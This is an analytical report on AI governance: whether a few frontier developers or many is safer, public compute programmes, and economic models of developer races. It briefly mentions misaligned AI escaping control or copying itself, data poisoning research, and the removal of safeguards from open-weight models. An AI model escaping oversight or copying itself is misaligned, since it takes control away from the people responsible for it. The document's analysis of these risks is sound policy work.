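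Publishing a model's weights would give more researchers access without adding frontier developers, but it also lets people remove its safeguards. Supporters say these altered models help security researchers understand how AI behaves. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this was plausible but she didn't "really buy it", because misuse is so hard to prevent once a model is public. A developer could avoid most of that risk by giving full access only to vetted researchers. But the developer could then choose its own critics, unless someone else did the vetting.

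### State control of a few companies

States have usually brought powerful military technology under their own control. Leicht expects the American government to do the same with frontier AI, and thinks the industry's structure makes this easy. Unlike encryption, frontier AI depends on large data centres, enormous investment and the government's goodwill. The companies will accept a lot of control to stay in business, and the government needs them to stay ahead of other countries.

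Leicht thinks the process has already begun, without much planning. American officials have asked developers to delay releases, and the developers have agreed, partly out of alarm at their own models and partly for fear of something worse. When the government felt left out, it used export controls to take one of Anthropic's models off the market. An executive order now has the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decide which models count as a security matter, and lets the government see them before anyone else, though this early access is officially voluntary. Leicht expects officials who see a worrying model first to start finding reasons to hold it back.

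RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly takes the export controls as evidence of the power the United States can exert over any AI company. The government wouldn't need to own the company. *Soft nationalization* uses its title as a term for the policies through which a state can direct a privately owned industry.

Leicht thinks such control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and watch for anyone trying to catch up. Earlier technologies tended to spread whether or not governments liked it, but a government with a permanent lead might be able to stop AI from spreading.

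Having more developers would not fully protect against this. Fifty developers would probably still rent from the same few cloud companies and use chips from the same factory in Taiwan, and a government could pressure those suppliers. The concentration of the hardware matters more here than the number of developers. Advocates of compute governance rely on that same concentration to make regulation possible, so it is hard to keep AI regulable without also leaving developers exposed to this kind of pressure.

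Leicht thinks the security risks are real and still wants governments involved, but his remedies are meant to divide control among several bodies. He wants civilian agencies to share the work with intelligence agencies, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become so good at testing models that the government has little reason to take over. He admits that none of this would stop a government determined to get its way.

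### A single Western project

The extreme case is a single project that does all the West's work on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought's 2024 paper tentatively concludes that this would probably be worse than having several projects, because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

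A single project would reduce racing among Western developers. The gain would be smaller if the alternative were well-regulated companies, which might also race less, or if teams inside the project still competed with each other.

Pooling American chips in one project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. A longer lead would give the United States room to slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, and bureaucracy and a lack of competition could slow the American project. The bureaucracy might be an advantage for anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly. Even with a large lead, a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

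The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target. The authors think it would probably protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

A single Western project would more clearly concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, and it would have little commercial reason to share its best systems with the public. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be. The project could face legal limits or be required to let other companies sell its services, but the authors have seen no plan that would reliably hold once the project became very powerful.

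They also reject the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. Larger training runs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The frontier currently has five developers, which fits this view.

Much depends on how likely one thinks humans are to lose control of AI. The authors estimate a less than 10% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers), and they note that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who thought the risk was several times higher, and that a single project would reduce it substantially, could agree with them about the concentration of power and still want the single project.

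## The case for overseeing large developers while widening access

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), the academics Asawa and Gonzalez argue that the choice between trusting a few companies and letting powerful models spread without safeguards is a false dichotomy. They accept the fears of losing control of AI and of concentrating power as legitimate, but think the quarrel between the two camps has kept people from looking for other answers. People who take this view want governments to oversee whoever operates at the frontier. They also want researchers outside the companies to have enough compute and access to study the most capable systems, find their faults and improve them.

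### Between secrecy and open release

Asawa and Gonzalez don't think governments should simply take the companies' word on safety, since the companies could gain from rules that keep rivals out. Outside evaluations only partly solve this problem as long as developers set the terms, including how much testers may publish.

Open weights don't solve the problem either, because people can remove a model's safeguards. Someone would also have to pay to train an open model as good as the best closed ones, and it isn't clear how investors would get their money back. A government might then forbid its release. The American government has already restricted Anthropic's most capable models, even though they have safeguards. Weaker open models are less dangerous, but they leave the leading companies as powerful as before.

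Asawa and Gonzalez look for arrangements in between. Patents give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work. Regulators and outside scientists check the medicines that drug companies develop. For AI, trusted researchers might get secure access to a model's weights under rules that the developer doesn't control. These researchers could then give governments expert advice independent of the companies.

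Drug regulators can demand trial data because no company may sell a drug without their approval. An AI regulator with the same power could make any developer give researchers access to its models, but it would also be the kind of licensing board that Howard expected companies to capture. A narrower law could require this access and fine developers that refuse, without giving anyone the power to block a release.

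### A research commons

Outside researchers also need somewhere to work. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes a "research commons" where people from universities and industry would work together with frontier-scale compute, the best models and technical support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute. Konwinski is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who, according to Semafor, put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a non-profit that funds computer science research. He commented on a draft of Asawa and Gonzalez's essay, so the two essays are not independent support for the idea.

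Konwinski thinks safety comes from finding and correcting mistakes, as it did in aviation and medicine, and that this takes many people who are free to challenge one another. He gives the example of a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. He is bothered most by the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

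His main precedent is the internet, which grew from open protocols even though large telecoms and computing companies had reasons to prefer a closed system. The precedent is weaker for compute than for software. Anyone can copy a protocol at almost no cost, but a commons for AI would need a large budget, and someone would have to decide whose projects got the chips.

Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the budgets of the largest developers. He hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. This seems plausible for ideas researchers can test on small models, but less so for dangers that appear only in the largest ones.

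Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that the frontier developers set out to do something similar before the cost pushed them to create for-profit companies. They think permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists could prevent a repeat. That support would have to keep growing as fast as the cost of frontier research, and any support from AI companies would bring back some of the conflict of interest.

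### Five criteria for oversight

Oversight can itself concentrate power if it is badly designed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, offer five criteria for avoiding this. They wrote in August 2026 about the prospect that AI systems will do more and more AI research themselves. They were unsure whether slowing this down would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that governments would be unlikely to regret. Each measure should:

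- apply only to development work that could lead to serious harm that nobody can undo;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
- cost little, or be clearly useful, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely;
- not put the more cautious developers and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- not create a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

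Reporting duties meet these criteria more easily than licensing does. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents and be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. They describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even if the model involved was in use only inside the company. Such a duty would probably cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

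Fist and colleagues encourage companies to publish the science behind their progress but would not require it. Asawa and Gonzalez would probably find this too weak, since developers would still decide what outsiders learn. A voluntary system is also in tension with the fourth criterion, because a company that publishes more than its rivals may give away an advantage. Fist and colleagues think this risk is manageable, since most frontier companies in America and China probably know the general technical facts already.

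Public compute fits most of the criteria well. It doesn't slow anyone's use of AI, and scientists would find it useful even if the feared harms never occurred. How much it would reduce the concentration of power depends on its size.

### Public compute beside a frontier cluster

Academic researchers have little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, the chips used for most AI work, and about 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1,475,000 H100 GPUs in November 2026, the most of any known site.

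The main American programme for closing this gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that year that the pilot's systems had the power of about 5,000 H100 chips. One ageing supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of that and was due to close in October 2024. The time set aside for AI projects on all the systems allowed about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. If the pilot's systems and Colossus 2 both ran at full utilisation, Colossus 2 could do that much work in about 40 minutes.

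NAIRR has since grown from a pilot into a lasting programme. NSF, the American science agency that runs it, says the pilot supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to operate the programme. That money pays for coordination and support, so most of the chips still have to come from other programmes or companies.

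Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers free computing to researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. According to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), AIRR's Isambard-AI cluster has about 5,448 Nvidia chips and its Dawn cluster has 1,024 Intel chips. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Hazell (2026) reports in *UK Sovereign AI* that Cambridge has already launched Zenith, an upgrade with about six times Dawn's performance.

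The California Legislature's *CA SB53* pursues both oversight and wider access. It places duties on large developers, sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and requires a report on the plan by 1 January 2027. But California Compute, a coalition that supports the project, says CalCompute can start only if the legislature funds it. Regulating developers costs a state far less than buying chips, so oversight may arrive long before wider access.

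The European Union has larger ambitions. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) describes a call for up to seven "AI gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. The three larger sites must eventually have at least four times as many advanced processors as Europe's leading AI facility, and the other four at least three times as many. Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* reports that the best existing facilities have up to 25,000 processors, so a larger gigafactory would need about 100,000. No gigafactory exists yet, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the tender deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets.

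The largest planned American public system is Solstice, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. It will serve the department's own researchers. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes Solstice as in the early stages of development.

| System | Status | Approximate H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
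|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Running | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | Running | 1,019,000 | 69% |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | Running | 5,400 | 0.4% |
| NAIRR pilot (US) | 2024 estimate | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| NAIRR pilot without Summit | 2024 estimate | 600 | 0.04% |
| CalCompute (California) | Awaiting a plan | None yet | 0% |
| AIRR after twentyfold growth (UK) | Target for 2030 | 130,000 | 9% |
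| One larger gigafactory (EU) | Open to bids | 100,000–250,000 | 7–17% |
| Solstice (US) | In development | 250,000 | 17% |

The figures for future systems are rough. The British figure multiplies the 2025 chip count by twenty and treats each chip as one H100. The higher European figure and the one for Solstice assume chips like Nvidia's B300, which counts as about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). With such chips, all seven gigafactories at their minimum size would together roughly match Colossus 2's current computing power.

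By the time they open, the frontier will probably have advanced. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and expects Meta to have a site equal to 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. Britain's target of twentyfold growth over five years means doubling about every fourteen months, so it could meet that target and still fall further behind.

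### What a small public resource can do

No public system running today could support a serious rival to the leading developers, so public computing resources of this size do not change the concentration of power. If Isambard-AI did nothing else and ran at 25% utilisation, it would take about six months to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 and more than two years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

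Public supercomputers can do a lot for safety because checking a model takes much less compute than building one. The UK's AI Security Institute has used one of them, Isambard-AI, to study data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. If one copy of a frontier model needs a few dozen chips, Isambard-AI could run more than a hundred copies for researchers to test. The bigger obstacle is getting the model's weights, which buying more chips doesn't solve.

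For now, the companies provide much of the access themselves. *After the Award* (2026) examines ten programmes that help researchers use advanced AI, six of which are run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Two more give out credits for Anthropic's models or Google's cloud. NAIRR offers credits for company models alongside its own computing.

Researchers may do different kinds of work depending on whether they receive credits or time on public machines. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that researchers with credits were less likely to use open-weight models, while those with time on public machines were more likely to use them and to build on AI methods. This is only a correlation, and researchers who already wanted to work with closed models may have chosen credits. But a government that wants to support independent critics has some reason to offer time on its own machines rather than credits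 for the companies' products.

Governments could also attach conditions to their money. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) suggests requiring anyone who accepts public AI funding to open their systems to auditors. This would work for a university or a start-up, but the leading developers can refuse the money, so giving auditors access to their models would require a law. The paper also warns that public projects have spread their resources so thinly that none has had enough compute for a frontier model.

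Public compute does not automatically reach a wide range of users, either. Cambridge, Oxford and three large London universities accounted for 82% of early use of the AIRR, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the American and European programmes provide computing to researchers but fall well short of letting them govern it.

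### What a frontier-sized one would add

A commons able to train its own frontier models would need something like OpenAI's Abilene site, which Epoch AI estimates cost $31.2 billion to build. At the same cost per unit of compute, Konwinski's $100 million would buy the equivalent of about 3,300 H100s. A group of governments could afford much more. Belfield points out that some large oil fields and gas terminals have cost $20–50 billion, and suggests that allied countries and companies pool their money to build a shared frontier cluster. The commons would also have to keep buying chips and hire people who have trained large models, most of whom work for the large developers.

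If the public project succeeded, it would be another frontier developer. In the earlier illustration, where each developer has a 5% chance of a reckless release, adding a sixth would raise the combined risk from 23% to 26%. If the public project were careful enough to reduce its own chance to 1%, the combined risk would rise by less than one percentage point. Both figures assume that the other five developers behave as before, but even a cautious public entrant might make them race harder.

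Security would be difficult too. A commons is useful because many people can work with its models, but any of them might leak or steal the weights. It could limit full access to a small vetted staff, but it would then look much like the closed companies it was meant to balance. A better compromise might be to let many researchers run experiments on protected machines without letting them copy the weights. Someone would still have to decide which experiments to allow.

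A country might accept these risks to avoid depending on foreign companies. In June 2026 the American export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls this the whole case for national AI. A second supplier would give countries some protection from such decisions, but would not necessarily make either supplier's models safer.

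The European gigafactories are closer to this kind of industrial policy than to Konwinski's commons. Industry will lead them, governments will buy time on their machines, and frontier training is among the intended uses. If a European company used one to catch up with American developers, customers would have more choice. But the governments responsible for overseeing that company would have spent billions helping it succeed, which could make them reluctant to stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

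## What formal models say about the number of competitors

A public developer that joined the frontier might make the existing companies race harder or less hard. Nobody can test this by adding and removing developers, so economists study simplified mathematical models. For each model, they specify what developers want and what they can do, then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Several of the models imply that more competitors bring more danger, but in one of them two competitors can be the most dangerous number. The difference comes mostly from assumptions about the resources an extra developer uses and the danger it adds.

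### Why extra rivals can raise the risk

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be. More care lowers the chance of disaster but also the team's chance of finishing first. Polborn (2025) notes in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that the other teams in this model stop as soon as one succeeds, so only the winner's level of care matters.

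The winner of such a race can take only as much care as its lead allows, and extra teams shrink the lead. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the best and second-best of *N* teams is 1/(*N* + 1). That is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the best of five teams can do much less safety work before another team overtakes it.

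Knowing how rivals are doing can raise the risk for a similar reason. A team that can't see its rivals' progress may decide that cutting corners isn't worth it. If two teams learn that they are almost level, each knows that a small cut in safety could win the race, and that the other knows it too. But a team that learns it is far ahead could feel less pressure to cut corners, so this knowledge can also lower the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a 2022 model in which making capabilities public usually reduces risk. The exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

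*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total, the industry puts more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does. A fixed total is a reasonable assumption in the short run, because cloud companies already can't meet the demand for chips. A sixth frontier developer would have to take many of its chips from a supply that the other five also want.

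The model also has a critical market size. Once the number of firms exceeds it, a firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but it races anyway. Suppose, for example, that AGI would bring the winner a gain of 10, every firm would lose 20 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival carries on can expect −8, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the gain. Dziuda makes this point in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It would explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

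In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes a disaster less likely if the number of firms is below the critical size, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but more likely if the number is above it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A high compute barrier limits the number of firms but doesn't support the remaining ones, since the cost of compute reduces how much safety research a given budget will buy.

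According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more careful too, even though it would add a competitor. The paper's claim is limited to "some environments" and depends on the public project staying cautious once it has rivals.

### What it takes to accept a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. His model covers the period from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. In his main case, slower research reduces the danger because safety knowledge has longer to build up. Developers keep slowing down until another month would no longer remove enough danger to be worth the wait. Gan calls the amount they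 require the *hurdle*:

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1) × Π ÷ (Π + *NB*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much developers prefer to be paid sooner. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps a developer win. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one month multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a lead of a year multiplies them by about 2.5.
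- Π (capital pi) is the value of the prize, which is commercial leadership.
- *B* is what each developer is worth at the end if there is no disaster, not counting the prize. Gan makes the prize three times as large as *B*.

With three developers, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% of a developer's expected value: 0.25% from receiving the prize sooner and 2.5% from a better chance of winning it. A developer that waits an extra month alone gives this up but removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of avoiding disaster by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, in relative terms, for example from 25% to about 27%.

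If a rule delayed all three equally, none would fall behind the others, and the delay would remove the full amount of danger. The hurdle would then be only *r*, or 0.25%.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
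| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Putting *N* = 5 into the formula gives the hurdle for five developers. Four and five developers have the same risk because each spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety, so none can put more than 95% into capability research. The frontier has five developers by compute, so on these numbers losing one would not change the risk, and the barrier would have to reduce the field to three or fewer to make AI any safer.

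These percentages depend on the inputs Gan chose and are not forecasts. He took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He then chose κ so that three developers would put half their compute into research. The row for three developers therefore repeats his assumptions, and the model is useful for comparing the other rows with it.

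The comparison also depends on the starting risk. If a full-speed race carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the hurdle for three developers would be only 1.7% a month. If the risk were below about 12%, no value of κ would make developers choose to spend half their compute on research, because impatience and their neglect of the danger to others would already push them past half. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5–10%. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed race, but someone who put the risk of such a race in that range would need different numbers throughout.

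### When extra rivals don't make each developer race harder

The table assumes that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are, so each developer's share shrinks as more join. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is hard to defend for five companies that each train their own dangerous model. Gan therefore also tries a version in which every developer adds the same fixed amount of danger. His formula then gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five developers, so a developer with four rivals has as strong a reason to race as a developer with one.

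The hurdle falls beyond three developers because each developer's expected share of the prize shrinks, while the business it would lose in a disaster stays the same size. Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five. Even with the same incentives, five developers are more dangerous than two because there are more places where something can go wrong.

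Polborn gets a similar result with a different model, in which developers choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive but also more likely to cross a danger point that nobody knows in advance. The developer with the loosest restrictions determines the danger for everyone, so a more careful developer would become less competitive without making anyone safer. All of them therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, and the developer that values winning most determines how cautious those restrictions can be.

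In this model, a single developer would be the most careful and two rivals can be the most reckless. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to take a risk for it. Polborn says this holds if the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a disaster. More exactly, under his mathematical condition, a third rival makes things worse only if the prize is worth more than the loss.

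The number of competitors affects Polborn's condition exactly as it affects Gan's version with fixed danger per developer. The two models differ on whether two or three rivals have the strongest reason to race only because Gan sets the prize at three times the loss. Gan's ratio may suit a company that counts only its own lost business, but Polborn's case is more plausible for executives who expect a disaster to kill them and their families.

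Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which adding firms always shifts resources towards speed, so the papers' different results don't reflect a split between optimistic and pessimistic economists. The 2026 paper assumes that an extra firm takes resources from a shared pool, whereas the earlier one assumes that it takes nothing from other firms and that firms lose nothing directly by showing restraint. If chips are scarce, the 2026 paper is probably the better guide.

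### Slowing down alone or together

Gan calculates what would happen if one of three racing developers acted alone and cut its research to the level of the common rule, 0.06% of its compute. Its two rivals would reduce their research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction if the rule applied to all three.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also say that binding commitments can help. If one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of a developer without it, where *N* is the number of developers. That threshold is three times with three developers and fifteen times with five. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. A company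 that hopes to lead by example therefore has a better chance when it has fewer rivals, which is a point in favour of high barriers.

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three would not last because each would gain by breaking it. A binding rule would work far better, but the 6% risk depends on almost stopping capability research and extending the timeline from 18 months to nearly six years. If the rule could delay progress by at most a year, the risk would be 47%.

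Requiring more safety work helps less if developers can respond by speeding up their research. If all three developers had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would feel safe enough to raise their research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall, but only to 54%. Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, to have the same weakness.

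Gan's other remedy is for every developer to immediately publish everything it learns about making models more capable. Research by one developer would then advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead in the contest for the prize. Each developer would also have to weigh the danger of moving the whole industry forward, not just itself. In the model, developers slow to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone forcing them to.

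The result depends on publication being complete and instant. A developer that published late would keep its lead for as long as it waited, and one that kept some research private would have a reason to race again. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, which Gan leaves out. He mainly models the danger of developers losing control of an AI, so in his model publication does not make it easier for criminals to build a dangerous one. Real open-weight releases raise all these problems.

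Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms could hold back without a government or a binding agreement forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible only when the more advanced firm advances beyond what that knowledge can make safe.

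They describe a way of taking turns. The firm in front pauses while the other catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. This resembles Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of the very best models while others catch up. It requires the leader to give up its lead, which it will do only if the danger to its own profits is large enough:

- If the risk is low, the firms race, and they can't sustain a joint pause at the safe level.
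- If the risk is moderate, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If the risk is high, constant racing stops being an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In one example of the middle case, both firms would earn more if both held back. But a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5% less than it would by racing. Both firms may therefore race even if neither is reckless, because each expects the other to.

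Faster safety progress and more patient firms make holding back easier, but secrecy makes it harder. A firm that can develop a model in private for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, a pause may then work only if new models become visible quickly. This supports the argument that having few developers helps because outsiders can watch them, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model the benefit comes from the watching. They study only two firms, so they can't show how much harder a pause would be with five.

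The "low" risk in this model may still be very high for everyone else, because the firms count only the profits they would lose. A danger that the public would not accept could be too small to make either firm slow down.

### Price and entry are different barriers

Expensive compute can affect safety by keeping new developers out and by changing how much compute existing developers buy and what they use it for. Jensen and colleagues model only the second effect. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. They describe the problem as a *safety tax*, the extra cost of deploying an AI system that follows human values compared with an equally capable one that doesn't.

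In their model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster depend on three numbers. α measures how quickly safety improves with more safety compute, β measures how quickly performance improves with more performance compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 2, doubling a system's performance divides its odds of being safe by four unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 29%.

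For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason is easiest to see by starting with more compute instead of less. If a developer multiplies everything it spends on safety and performance by *c*, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of:

*c*^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Two developers each start with an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, or odds of four to one. Cheaper compute then lets each use four times as much for both purposes.

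| How much harder safety gets with performance | Change in each developer's odds | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | Halved | Falls from 64% to 44% |
| θ = 1 | None | Stays at 64% |
| θ = 0.5 | Up by about 41% | Rises from 64% to 72% |

Making compute more expensive has the reverse effect. It helps if safety is falling behind performance, and does harm if developers would have used cheap chips to make their systems safer. Nobody has measured θ well for frontier AI. Someone who expects more capable systems to be much harder to control should also expect θ to be high, which favours expensive compute.

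The developers in this model can't enter or leave the race, so the model doesn't show what happens when high costs keep a sixth company out. A government could also keep compute expensive without limiting the number of competitors, by taxing chips while helping newcomers pay for them. Or it could limit the number of competitors by selling compute cheaply to a few licensed companies and refusing everyone else.

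Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising a single developer. A small subsidy can increase the danger by intensifying the race. A very large one makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend its cheap compute on safety. Subsidising the most careful company usually improves safety if it takes the problem much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more careful. A public AI project that was slightly safer and slightly behind could have the same problem.

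### Similar technology and early release

With few developers, there may also be few kinds of AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies whose systems are likely to have the same faults. Each company can release its AI now or test it first and decide later. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. An unsafe system can do great harm after release, but the company can then withdraw it to prevent further harm.

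In their model, similar technology makes a premature release more likely. A company gains most from releasing first when its rival's product is also safe, because it can then take customers the rival would otherwise have competed for. A rival with an unsafe product would probably never have competed for them. Suppose each product has a 60% chance of being safe. The chance that both are safe is 36% if the two are independent, but 60% if they are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, so the expected reward for rushing is larger when the products are similar.

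In the earlier illustration of reckless releases, having few developers helped less when they all shared a flaw. Choi and colleagues add a reason to worry about shared flaws even with only two companies. The similarity that makes the companies' mistakes coincide also gives each a stronger incentive to release too soon.

Competition can also delay releases. If testing is unreliable and the two products are alike, each company may wait to learn from the other's release, and both may wait longer than is best for them jointly. This result matters less for the worst dangers, because the model assumes that a company can withdraw a faulty product. If a system had escaped its developer's control or copied itself elsewhere, no one would have a second period in which to correct the mistake.

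Choi and colleagues suggest making companies liable for more of the harm, reducing the advantage of going first, and encouraging more varied technology. They compare one company with two, so their results give reason to worry about competition but little basis for choosing between five companies and eleven.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

Models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20%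 chance of being the last.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The results supported neither of the main predictions registered before the experiment. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

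A later search through the data for other patterns produced the main finding. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In an even race, a player who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which firms race because they expect each other to.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

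Every participant had exactly one opponent, so the experiment can't show whether people race less when they have fewer rivals. The game also rewarded rushing in every round. When both players chose Unsafe, each earned two points, twice what each earned when both chose Safe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it harmed nobody else. An AI disaster would harm careful people as well as reckless ones, which might make people more cautious or more resigned.

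### What the models leave out

In most of these models, getting ahead brings a large reward, care reduces speed or competitive strength, and developers ignore much of the harm they could do to others. If the first company to reach a milestone doesn't gain a lasting advantage, there should be less racing, whatever the number of competitors. In Gan's model, three developers face a 75% chance of disaster, but that would fall to 12% if the prize no longer rewarded speed.

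The models also treat the number of developers as given, so they don't explain why a compute barrier excludes some companies and not others. If it favours those that can raise the most money, the companies that remain may value winning more than those it excludes. That would matter a great deal in Polborn's model, where the developer that most wants to win sets the level of risk for everyone. The models also leave out investors, who could demand faster releases.

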